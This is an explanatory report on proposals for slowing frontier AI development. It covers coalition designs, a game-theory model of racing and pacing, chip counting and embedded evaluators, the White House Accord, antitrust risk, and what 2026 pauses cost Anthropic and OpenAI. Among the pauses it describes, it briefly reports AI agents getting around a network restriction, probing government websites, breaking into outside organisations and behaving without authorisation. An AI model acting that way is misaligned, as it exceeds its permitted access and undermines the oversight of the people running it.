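The METR evaluator at Planned Obsolescence likes full transparency but acknowledges that governments would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up enormously valuable intellectual property, and that the United States would lose much of its lead over China. The companies would keep their chips and customers, but their investors would lose much of the value of the secret methods they had paid for.

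The joint project proposed by Abecassis and colleagues would require less of its members. They would keep the intellectual property they already had and share what they developed together, including trade secrets, which matter more than patents in this industry. This arrangement suits a new project, which has no secrets to lose, but it wouldn't get OpenAI or Anthropic to disclose their existing methods, which a reviewer needs to see.

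The loss of the American lead would also make the deal attractive to China. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A would give Beijing access to algorithms and time to catch up, and that these are the concessions Washington is most likely to refuse. If the deal kept the United States firmly ahead, Beijing would see it as a way of holding China back. Alexander expects China to agree because it is losing the race and would prefer an enforced tie. That partly supports Friedman's argument, since a country that is winning has little reason to want a tie unless it fears the race itself.

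The American government would therefore have to believe that continuing to race was more dangerous than losing its lead. Kokotajlo told Axios that it is worth recommending what would be good even to an audience that probably won't listen. He has since suggested an easier start, in which the United States regulates its own companies and then invites China to match it. He told 80,000 Hours that Chinese developers build largely on American progress, so slowing the United States would slow China too. If he's right, the United States could begin without giving China anything.

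### Can a coalition stay open and still decide quickly?

A coalition that admits every willing country may be unable to act in time. Abecassis and colleagues concede that slow consensus has hampered some earlier international projects, so they want an appointed leadership with freedom to act. But this freedom will cause friction when a decision divides the members, such as whether to delay a model that some of them urgently want. Members that have paid for guaranteed access will expect a say in it.

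Plan A avoids the problem by giving most countries very little power. The United States and China would set the ceiling, and each country would regulate its own companies. Alexander describes the other countries as observers who don't really vote. They would agree to follow the rules in exchange for access to the AIs, data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth. Two governments can change a limit faster than 50 can, but the other 48 would be exposed to whatever risk those two accepted.

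The joint project would give its members a real share of control but might keep its models closed to everyone else. Plan A would open the research to the whole world, while two governments kept control of the pace.

Openness about research is also much harder to undo than a rule about voting. If Plan A's deal collapsed, the parties could destroy the newer data centres, but they couldn't take back the published algorithms. Many more companies would then know how to build a frontier model, and the leaders' advantage would be smaller. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, closely matched teams take fewer precautions than a team with a comfortable lead, so the race after a failed coalition could be more dangerous than the one before it.

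## When can rivals hold each other to a slower pace?

An agreement to slow down lasts only while each party expects to lose by breaking it. If no law punishes a party that cheats, its rival has to, and the obvious way is to start racing again. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, work out when that threat is strong enough to deter cheating. Each side chose only once in the race games described earlier, but in this model two firms watch each other and can change speed at any moment, so a firm can slow down today and still respond tomorrow if its rival doesn't.

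### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

Each firm picks a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (as fast as it can go). Its capability is the total of its past speeds, and the frontier is the capability of whichever firm is ahead. A safety threshold, which stands for the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. The capability of a firm at full speed therefore grows faster than the threshold, while a firm at speed g keeps pace with it.

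A disaster can't happen while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above the threshold, both firms face a hazard that either stays constant or rises as the frontier moves further above it. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Pausing doesn't end the hazard immediately, because existing systems remain above the threshold until safety catches up.

Until a disaster happens, a firm's profit is

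e^(α × own capability − β × rival's capability)

Here α measures how much a firm gains from its own progress, and β measures how much it loses from its rival's progress. Fudenberg and Koh assume that α is larger, so progress by both firms makes both richer. The firms discount future profits at rate r.

They compare two strategies. A firm that follows the racing strategy goes at full speed whatever happens. The pacing strategy depends on where the firms stand:

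- A firm that is behind races until it catches up.
- A firm that is ahead either lets its rival catch up or races on, whichever pays more.
- Firms that are level race up to the threshold and then move along it at speed g. If they are a little above it, they pause until safety catches up. If they are far above it, they race.

A pair of strategies is an equilibrium if, from any position the two firms might reach, neither could do better by changing only its own strategy.

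### Why slowing together is cheaper than slowing alone

The arithmetic is simplest when the hazard has the same value λ everywhere above the threshold. Take two firms that are level with each other and with the threshold. If both race, their profits grow at a rate of α − β, but the hazard reduces the expected value of those profits at a rate of λ. If both pace, profits grow more slowly, at g(α − β), with no hazard. Joint pacing is at least as good for both when

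g(α − β) ≥ (α − β) − λ

which rearranges to

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

A firm whose rival will race regardless needs a much higher hazard before slowing down is worthwhile. If it isn't ahead, slowing down doesn't help, because the rival's model determines the danger. If it is ahead, it gives up 1 − g units of capability by spending a year at speed g instead of full speed. That lowers the logarithm of its profit by (1 − g)α and avoids a hazard of λ, so slowing down alone is worthwhile only when λ is greater than (1 − g)α. When the rival slows down too, each firm keeps the (1 − g)β of log profit that the other's progress would have taken, so the cutoff is lower by that amount.

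This example uses invented numbers to show the size of the effect. One unit of capability is what a firm gains in a year at full speed, and α = 0.6, β = 0.4, g = 0.5 and r = 0.3. Each unit a firm gains then multiplies its own profit by about 1.8 and cuts its rival's by a third. The cutoffs are 0.1 and 0.3 a year. The table gives the value of each course in multiples of a firm's current yearly profit.

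| Hazard above the threshold | Both pace | Both race | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 a year (5% chance of disaster within a year) | 5.0 | 6.7 | Racing |
| 0.12 a year (11%) | 5.0 | 4.5 | Racing and pacing |
| 0.20 a year (18%) | 5.0 | 3.3 | Racing and pacing |
| 0.40 a year (33%) | 5.0 | 2.0 | Pacing |

The AI Futures Project proposed capping the hazard at 1 percent a month, or 0.12 a year. At that level, the firms face a stag hunt played over years, in which both would be better off if both paced, but a firm that expects its rival to race does better by racing too.

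When both firms prefer joint pacing to a joint race, that preference is enough to make pacing an equilibrium here only because each firm sees the other's capability immediately. If one firm speeds up, its rival does the same at once, so cheating leads only to a joint race, which both like less than pacing. If the rival noticed late, the firm that cheated would keep a lead, and the shared preference would no longer be enough. In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, both players prefer joint restraint, but each still gains by cheating.

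In the first row of the table, where the hazard is 0.05 a year, the firms race forever, and the chance of disaster reaches 39 percent within ten years. That should worry everyone outside the firms. The firms accept the risk because Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm loses only its own future profits in a disaster. Firms that also cared about the harm to other people would start pacing at a lower hazard.

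Firms can also cooperate in ways that are unsafe and that the public wouldn't choose. When the hazard plus the discount rate is below α, as in the second row, both firms can earn more by taking turns developing above the threshold than by pacing. Each accepts some danger during its rival's turn in return for its own turn.

### Large leads and late starts

A leader gives up the most by pacing, because it has to let its rival catch up. With the same invented numbers and a hazard of 0.12, a leader at the threshold would accept this only if its lead were no more than about three months of work at full speed. At a hazard of 0.20, it would give up a lead of up to about 16 months, and at 0.40 it would give up any lead.

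Armstrong and colleagues found the opposite in their model, where a larger lead allowed more care. Their race ends when someone builds the first AI, so a leader can use its lead to work on safety and still win. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep competing for customers, and a firm earns money from its lead every year it stays ahead.

Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. A critic who debated Plan A with the AI Futures Project puts the American lead at perhaps eight months. With the example's numbers, the United States would accept a tie if it put the hazard at 0.20, but not if it put it at 0.12. The example's numbers are invented, but a real disagreement about risk could similarly decide whether a deal is possible.

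Starting late also makes pacing harder. If two equally advanced firms are already above the threshold, they have to pause while the hazard continues before they can pace safely. At a hazard of 0.12, they prefer this to racing only if safety can catch up within about five and a half months. If it would take longer, both would rather keep racing, even though both would have preferred to pace had they started sooner.

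### What safety progress and patience change

Faster safety research makes restraint easier, because a firm that keeps level with safety gives up less progress. At a hazard of 0.12, the firms in the example cannot sustain pacing if safety moves at a quarter of full speed. If it moves at nine tenths, pacing is an equilibrium and racing isn't. However, if the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, and rises slowly enough, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety moves almost as fast as capability.

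Patience helps only if the hazard grows with distance, because a patient firm then gives more weight to the greater dangers later in a race. With a constant hazard, the discount rate doesn't affect the cutoffs, but a stronger result does depend on it. If the hazard is below the lower cutoff and firms discount the future heavily enough, perpetual racing is the only possible outcome, whatever threats and promises they make. Discounting that heavily would require a very high rate, above 250 percent a year in the first row of the example.

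Several of the model's simplifications make restraint easier. There are only two firms, both can see exactly where the safety threshold is, and being ahead doesn't make a firm faster. Automated AI research would make a lead grow by itself, so a firm would lose more by giving it up. Real developers also disagree widely about how far safety has advanced. Another simplification makes restraint harder. Fudenberg and Koh assume that safety advances at the same speed whatever the firms do, so neither firm can make pacing safer by paying for more research. Nobody has measured α, β or g for an AI company, so the results are best read as showing only the direction of each factor's effect.

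### How long can a firm hide a better model?

Because a developer's strongest model is often unreleased, Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that can hide their progress for a fixed time before deployment. A firm can then race in secret while its rival keeps to the slower pace. When the rival finds out, it can race too, but it never catches up because both firms have the same top speed.

In the example, a lag of six months lets a cheat build a lead worth three months at full speed. Six months is roughly the longest lag at which pacing survives if the hazard is 0.12. If the hazard is 0.20, pacing survives a lag of nearly three years, because a cheat has more to fear from the race that follows. If the hazard is below the lower cutoff, rivals have no reason to slow down, and pacing is not an equilibrium, however open they are.

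The weakest assumption in this part is that a hidden model has no value and poses no danger until its maker deploys it. The attack on Hugging Face came from an internal test, and companies use unreleased models in their own research, so secret progress can be both dangerous and valuable during the lag.

The two main proposals for shortening that lag are to count chips and to put outsiders inside the companies.

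### Counting chips and data centres

Plan A begins with hardware because so few companies make it. As Astral Codex Ten describes it, the United States and China would order chip designers such as Nvidia and Huawei, and manufacturers such as TSMC and SMIC, to supply only licensed customers. Each country would send inspectors to check. Most existing chips are hard to hide because they are in data centres as big as small cities that use as much power as a power plant produces. The two governments would trace the rest through sales records, then move the chips to licensed sites where each could inspect the other's.

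The AI Futures Project, which designed the plan, estimates that this search could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. No government has tried the plan. On the 2025 chip count used by Abecassis and colleagues, the missing 1.5 percent would be equivalent to about 3,500 Nvidia H100s in China and 16,000 in the United States.

Sales records are the part of a chip count most likely to fail. In November 2026, Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* mentioned an American investigation into possible smuggling of AI chips. Smugglers choose routes that leave misleading records. China is also buying few of the Nvidia chips it is allowed to buy because it is building up its own industry. A count would therefore rely increasingly on Chinese manufacturers' records.

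To learn what a chip is doing after they find it, inspectors would need equipment that monitors the work inside the data centre. Astral Codex Ten says this equipment would take one to two years to get ready. If governments waited for a treaty before building it, they would have to trust each other until it was ready.

Monitoring on this scale would also reduce people's privacy. The critic of Plan A objects that governments would have physical access to nearly everything people ask an AI to do, and that the rules against keeping customers' data would cover only a small share of the world's chips. The AI Futures Project answered that the plan would still work acceptably if those rules covered a much larger share. Wider coverage would help, but the critic is right that a government could later drop the rules and keep the access.

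### What an embedded evaluator could tell a rival

Chip counts also miss progress that comes from better methods, which only someone inside the company can see. Amodei's September proposal for pacing starts with embedded evaluators, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight for companies considering such agreements.

Fudenberg and Koh argue that such evaluators would make pacing possible in more cases, because a rival would learn of a secret sprint before deployment. Firms could therefore gain by committing to openness in advance.

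But the benefit depends on what the evaluator may pass on. If secrecy were as strict as in METR's first embedded assessment, an evaluator might help the company find its own mistakes, but a rival would learn nothing, so the lag would be as long as before.

A developer can show rivals that it is keeping to an agreed pace without revealing its methods. An evaluator could publish only whether the company is complying, and do so on a fixed schedule so that rivals would treat a missing report as a warning. The evaluator would need to see every large training run, including any that the company had handed to a partner or run on chips rented abroad.

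### What inspectors cannot settle

Even with perfect inspection, the parties would still have to decide what counts as a breach. A chip counter can show that a run used twice the agreed computing power, but the parties would have to judge for themselves whether a new training method had made a model too dangerous, because no instrument measures that.

In Plan A's scenario, a Chinese company gets promising results in 2031 with models that keep learning after release. Chinese regulators think the method is fine, but US regulators want to ban it. The dispute reaches the two presidents, who bargain, threaten and shout until China agrees to a ban that binds both countries.

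The critic finds this inadequate, because countries usually sign agreements to replace that kind of contest with a procedure, such as the World Trade Organization's system for settling disputes. The stakes would be unusually high under Plan A, since each country could destroy the other's computing power but would lose its own in doing so. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect a missile launch. The equivalent alarm for AI would be a panel of experts who often disagree, and a government might suspect that its rival was using the experts' doubts as a pretext. A country whose economy depended less on AI could even gain by setting off the destruction.

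The AI Futures Project replied that it had debated how much structure to impose, and that openness with case-by-case bargaining would still be far better than what exists now. It invited the critic to propose a better procedure. That is a fair answer to someone who prefers no deal, but it will satisfy a government less, because a government has to know what it is signing. A workable agreement would probably need to start with things both sides can count, such as the size of training runs, and leave disputes about methods to a body both had accepted beforehand.

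### The White House Accord

What companies and governments have actually signed is much weaker. On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI company signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump ("super intelligence" is his administration's term for AI). Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) sets out its four layers of control:

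- Each company monitors its models during training and use, including for hacking and for biological and chemical threats.
- An internal team checks that the monitoring works and fixes what doesn't.
- An outside auditor checks it independently.
- A committee of independent board members reviews the audits and sees that the company acts on them.

The Accord sets no speed limit and is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". It fits on one page (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). *Incumbent Advantage*, a post on the opinion blog AI Central, counts 308 words, with "should" throughout and no deadlines, named auditors or penalties. It adds that every signatory already had controls like these. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

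Some of the Accord's commitments now have dates. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies had agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then.

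These steps could catch careless work, but they do little for pacing. The auditor's findings go to a company's own board, so its rivals still can't tell whether it is sprinting, and each signatory can keep every promise in the Accord without slowing down. The Accord would be more useful if the auditors could publish what they found about each company's internal models. It might also give the companies a routine for outside checks that a later speed limit could use.

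### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026, the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents to each other, but they have not moved towards slowing AI down. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which are almost identical except that the Americans wrote "super intelligence" where the Chinese wrote "AI". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the next meeting was due by November.

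On 10 November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen the following week. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The Chinese account also included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough.

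Trump's aims in the talks are unclear. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that he opposed global rules that might constrain AI. Mint, citing Fox News, reported that Trump said both leaders want regulations. He may have meant national regulations, but neither report makes this clear.

Bessent said more clearly that the military agreement had nothing to do with the competition over AI, and that American companies must keep their lead. Days before the summit, Washington had tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists the new limits among the strains on the improved relationship.

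The incident channel is still worth having. If an AI system trained in one country attacked computers in the other, a quick and credible message could keep a government from mistaking an accident for a deliberate attack. The channel might also give officials practice in believing each other about AI, which any later inspection scheme would need. But a government reports what it chooses to report, usually after something has gone wrong, so the channel does almost nothing to reveal a secret sprint. Washington currently tracks chips to keep them from China, whereas Plan A would require it to count them jointly with China and to open its own data centres in return.

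### May competitors agree to slow down?

Unlike governments, companies in the same country may break the law by agreeing to slow down. The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, prohibits agreements between rivals that unreasonably restrain trade. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that courts could see a pacing agreement as a deal to restrict output or slow innovation. A law that protects some joint research offers such agreements only partial protection.

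Lawyers disagree about how serious the legal risk is. In Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge says the companies have made their position hard to defend by describing their aim as slowing down. Competition economists first ask whether an agreement reduces output, and care less about the stated motive. Bergmayer thinks the companies should have talked about writing safety protocols together, with slower releases as a side effect.

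David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output in the long run. He thinks the doctrine of ancillary restraints would protect an agreement between rivals to slow down for that purpose. The doctrine lets rivals accept a restriction that is reasonably necessary to a legitimate joint project. A shared testing programme that delayed each release until the tests were finished would fit the doctrine better than a bare promise to go at half speed.

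A shared safety standard can also be illegal if it stops companies from exceeding it. European carmakers worked together on cleaner exhaust technology and then agreed not to do better than the law required. The European Commission fined them about $1 billion. AI companies that agreed on a set of safeguards would have to leave each company free to adopt stronger ones.

Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for certain conversations about safety. Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both new regulation and an antitrust exemption, because the two together could shield them from new competitors. According to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, OpenAI's chief lobbyist saw no need for a waiver just to discuss safety, and several experts agreed that existing law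 already allows it. The administration has since criticized the companies' request, according to the headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

Ferguson's suspicion is reasonable. A speed limit would suit the companies already at the frontier, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model two cooperating firms can earn more by sharing out the danger than by avoiding it. But the same officials have offered no other way for rivals to slow down together. Without a pact or a law that binds them all, each company is left to act alone.

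In September 2026, four subscribers filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, accusing them of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, as ABC15 reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). They claim the agreement makes their paid subscriptions less valuable. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, they accept that AI should slow down for safety but object to private companies arranging it among themselves. They date the coordination to the July statement about competitive pressure. Employees signed that statement, so it seems weak evidence of a deal between their employers.

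The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model avoid the legal problem because they never make an agreement. Each watches the other and races if the other does. American law generally tolerates rivals who adjust to each other's public behaviour without agreeing to. But two firms that are already racing can't safely reach the better equilibrium without communicating, because whichever slows first has to guess that the other will follow. They would have to discuss their plans and show each other their unreleased models, which is the kind of contact between competitors that worries antitrust lawyers most. An independent evaluator could pass on some of this information so that the companies don't exchange it directly. Getting government approval in advance would be legally safer still, but the companies would have to persuade officials like Ferguson that they were slowing down for everyone's benefit.

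## What does slowing down cost a company, and who pays?

A company that slows down alone still has to pay for its chips while its rivals keep selling. In the October 2026 prospectus for its stock-market listing, Anthropic told investors that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. The prospectus also describes in unusual detail how a frontier developer covers its expenses, which makes it possible to estimate what a pause costs.

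### Why customers, investors and suppliers reward speed

Anthropic's customers can leave quickly. About 80 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay for what they use (The Indian Express, *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks from AI*, 2026). They also prefer new models, and those less than six months old brought in more than 80 percent of the latest quarter's revenue (Yeni Şafak, *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*).

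If a company released nothing for six months, many customers would keep using its older models, so it wouldn't lose four fifths of its revenue, but they would expect to pay less. Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by 20 percent in September, and the research institute Epoch AI estimates that models anyone can download trail closed models by about four months. If that gap holds, a six-week delay uses up about a third of the time in which a developer can charge for being ahead.

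Anthropic's listing on 19 November 2026 raised $81.3 billion from the public and another $26 billion from selected companies, and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). The valuation is more than 18 times Anthropic's annualised revenue, so the shares are worth the price only if revenue keeps rising steeply.

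Investors also have a stake in automated AI research. Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic's business plan centers on AI that improves itself, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. A month later Amodei called the full version, in which people take no part in building the next model, "dangerous and ill-advised", according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). His view is compatible with the plan if people stay involved. But a shareholder who invested because of the plan has a reason to resist strict limits on full automation.

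Some of Anthropic's suppliers also own part of it. *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that Amazon has invested at least $13 billion and Google has committed up to $40 billion. In return, Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon and $114.5 billion with Google over the next decade or so, largely regardless of whether it uses the computing power. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that Nvidia, Microsoft and the chipmaker TSMC were among the buyers of the $26 billion block of shares. A slowdown would hurt these companies first as shareholders and later as suppliers, when Anthropic needed less from them.

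Anthropic's computing contracts could total $807 billion, according to Muppidi and Hirsch's *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that one of them, with Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, which Anthropic expected in December 2026. That is about twice what Anthropic spent each month on all its computing in the first half of the year. Either side can cancel this contract with 90 days' notice from early 2027, but many of the others don't allow this.

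A year earlier, in remarks reported by Storyboard18's *Anthropic Chief Dario Amodei warns of AI bubble*, Amodei had said that a developer has to decide how much computing power to buy years before it knows the demand, and can go bankrupt if it guesses too high. Once a developer has signed the contracts, it needs the growth that justified them. Anthropic's seven founders kept 50.1 percent of the votes, so they can overrule shareholders who want to go faster, but the company would still owe what it had agreed to pay for computing power.

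### What Anthropic and OpenAI earn

Only some of the financial figures are reliable. American rules require full-year accounts in a prospectus to be audited but allow unaudited figures for part of a year. OpenAI is still private, and its latest figures come from unnamed sources.

| Figure | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue, 2025 | $4.59 billion | Full-year accounts |
| Anthropic's revenue, first half of 2026 | $16.29 billion | Unaudited |
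| Anthropic's operating loss, first half of 2026 | $0.69 billion | Unaudited |
| Anthropic's revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | Unaudited |
| Anthropic's annualised revenue, 31 October 2026 | $81 billion | Company's own measure, unaudited |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, September 2026 | Near $70 billion | Unnamed sources |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, October 2026 | $50 billion | Unnamed source |

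Anthropic's net loss for the half-year was far larger, at $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge. The charge arose because the notes that the company would later convert into shares rose in value as the company did.

The two figures for OpenAI conflict. Axios reported the higher one in September. In October, one of Reuters' sources said that OpenAI had told investors it was at $50 billion and would reach $70 billion by the end of the year, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). The sources may have counted different things, and the two figures aren't good evidence of a trend. OpenAI was also reportedly seeking new funding at a $1.25 trillion valuation.

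Annualised revenue overstates a growing company's revenue for the year because it projects a recent period over all twelve months. In December 2025 Amodei spoke of $8 billion to $10 billion for that year, but the accounts later showed $4.59 billion. He was probably quoting the annualised figure.

### The pauses of 2026, one by one

Anthropic's longest delay of the year got little attention. The company held back its Mythos model from February to June, and Amodei wrote in October that this had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* recounts. Anthropic kept selling its other models, and its revenue was 145 percent higher in the second quarter than in the first.

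OpenAI's first pause followed the attack on Hugging Face. On 18 August it announced a two-week stop to the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Musk's company had released Grok 4.6 on 12 August, but OpenAI started rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than a week after the hold ended, so any commercial damage was hard to see.

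Anthropic's pause that summer was narrower. After its models broke into outside organisations, the company halted external cybersecurity tests and stopped using its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). OpenAI released Astra in the meantime. Anthropic kept working on its own products and released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei called on the industry to slow down.

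OpenAI's September pause was the broadest. The Press Trust of India reported that the company stopped all other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models after an agent in training got around a network restriction. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI set no date for restarting and said it would wait until it was confident it had further safeguards. It already had a new product on sale, which made the timing easier.

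A few days later, on 28 September, OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra over unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI had planned a public release in October, so its rivals did not have to compete with the new model that month. Zvi judged Opus 5.5 clearly the best model available and expected it to stay ahead at least until the next Astra. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker.

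OpenAI may therefore have lost its place at the top, but its revenue didn't visibly suffer. Reuters' source said OpenAI had told investors that its growth had sped up since it launched GPT-6 Astra. The company had also cut the prices of its cheaper models, which raised usage, so some of the growth may have come at the expense of profit.

Altman also put off OpenAI's stock-market listing. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that he said in September that OpenAI had too much safety work to do and would do it better as a private company. Yeni Şafak gives a more ordinary motive, that OpenAI wanted to see how the market received Anthropic first, though both could be true.

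Anthropic's latest delay is to pre-training, the long and expensive first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had moved the start for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and would extend it if safety work hadn't gone far enough. He said no particular incident prompted the decision, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The purpose was to make the model harder to steal and better aligned.

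Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues and will make up some, but far from all, of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). The company has also stopped general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. But it had released two such models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

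Tech Trenches objects that outsiders can't check the delay, because only Anthropic knew the original date and decides when the work is good enough. The blog still accepts that Anthropic postponed something, because the prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month and a false statement there would carry legal risk. An embedded evaluator with permission to publish could easily check whether the delay was real.

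### A rough price for six weeks

Amodei called a six-week delay "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, it would lose about half of its lead.

The financial cost can only be estimated roughly. In October Anthropic's annualised revenue grew by $10 billion. If the late arrival of its next model halted that growth for six weeks, annualised revenue would be about $14 billion lower than planned, or about $1.15 billion a month, until Anthropic caught up. This probably overstates the loss during the six weeks, since customers would keep finding uses for the models they already have. But the later loss would be larger if some of them left for a rival and stayed there.

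A delay can even bring in money at first. Anthropic named a shortage of computing power among its main risks. If it can use the chips reserved for pre-training to serve customers, it could earn more this winter than it would without the delay, and lose money only when its next model comes out late.

Anthropic can afford either outcome. It had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, and its listing raised over $100 billion more. The same six weeks would be much more frightening for a developer with a few months' money left and a rival about to release a better model.

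### How each posture is paid for

Investors fund a sprint in advance, hoping the company will win a large market share, but their willingness can change fast. Early in October, prospective buyers thought Anthropic might be worth up to $2 trillion. They lowered that to about $1.5 trillion after a briefing on its finances, and some were considering $1.1 trillion after technology shares fell on 5 November. A sprinting company that depends on such investors can run out of money for reasons unrelated to its models. Its investors and suppliers lose if it fails commercially, but if it loses control of what it builds, everyone else is harmed too, without having agreed to the risk. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, David Hsu of the Wharton School calls this a governance issue rather than an ordinary technology risk.

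A safety case takes staff and computing power that a company could have used for its next product. Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from capability work to safety and security, and is moving more than 100 others. They are a modest share of its roughly 5,300 employees, though they may be some of its scarcest people. Gan's full-speed company uses 5 percent of its computing capacity for safety research. For Anthropic, diverting another 5 percent would have cost about $450 million in the first half of 2026, equal to nearly two thirds of its operating loss.

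Turning customers away may cost more. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules, according to The Indian Express. That is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Some of these customers broke commercial terms but did nothing dangerous, and perfect enforcement is impossible. But Anthropic keeps earning from such customers while it investigates them, so better detection reduces its income. Shareholders bear that cost, and the people a misused model would have harmed benefit.

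An open coalition can draw on taxes or members' dues. The joint project that Abecassis and colleagues propose would need about $28 billion for a leading computing cluster and one frontier training run, by their own uncertain estimates. Anthropic's listing raised nearly four times as much. Governments can find $28 billion if they want to, and their project wouldn't depend on quarterly sales. But it would have to survive elections and budget disputes in every member country, and it would need the money again for the next model.

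If the coalition is a shared speed limit among companies, the cost to members is mostly delayed revenue, since none loses customers to another. But they would still have to pay for computing. Anthropic would still owe Google and Amazon for capacity it had booked expecting faster growth, unless its contracts make an exception for such a limit. A government that wanted companies to accept a long slowdown might have to deal with those contracts too.

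### Does caution pay?

Amodei has long argued that safety is good for business. In December 2025 he said that companies want models they can control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). That's plausible, but it applies to only one kind of caution. Customers will pay for a model that does what they ask and doesn't touch what they told it to leave alone. GPT-6.1 Astra failed on that point, so OpenAI may have protected its reputation by holding it back. Customers gain much less from better protection against theft of the weights, and nothing obvious from a start date in January. The commercial case for reliable models is strong, but companies tend to use it to justify delays it doesn't support.

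Caution is also supposed to help a company recruit. Amodei says that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Zvi likes the effect but sees that candidates' explanations could be misleading, because someone who wants to fit in at Anthropic has good reason to praise its caution. Skilled researchers are scarce and valuable, so even a small recruiting advantage could offset the cost of some safety work. Safety concerns can also lead researchers to leave. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at another AI company, resigned from Anthropic in September and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives.

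Anthropic's finances look at first like better evidence that investors reward restraint. The company disclosed its delay, described its risks over more than 90 pages, and then completed the largest stock-market listing on record. Its shares rose 15.9 percent to $106.45 on 30 November, the day of Amodei's essay.

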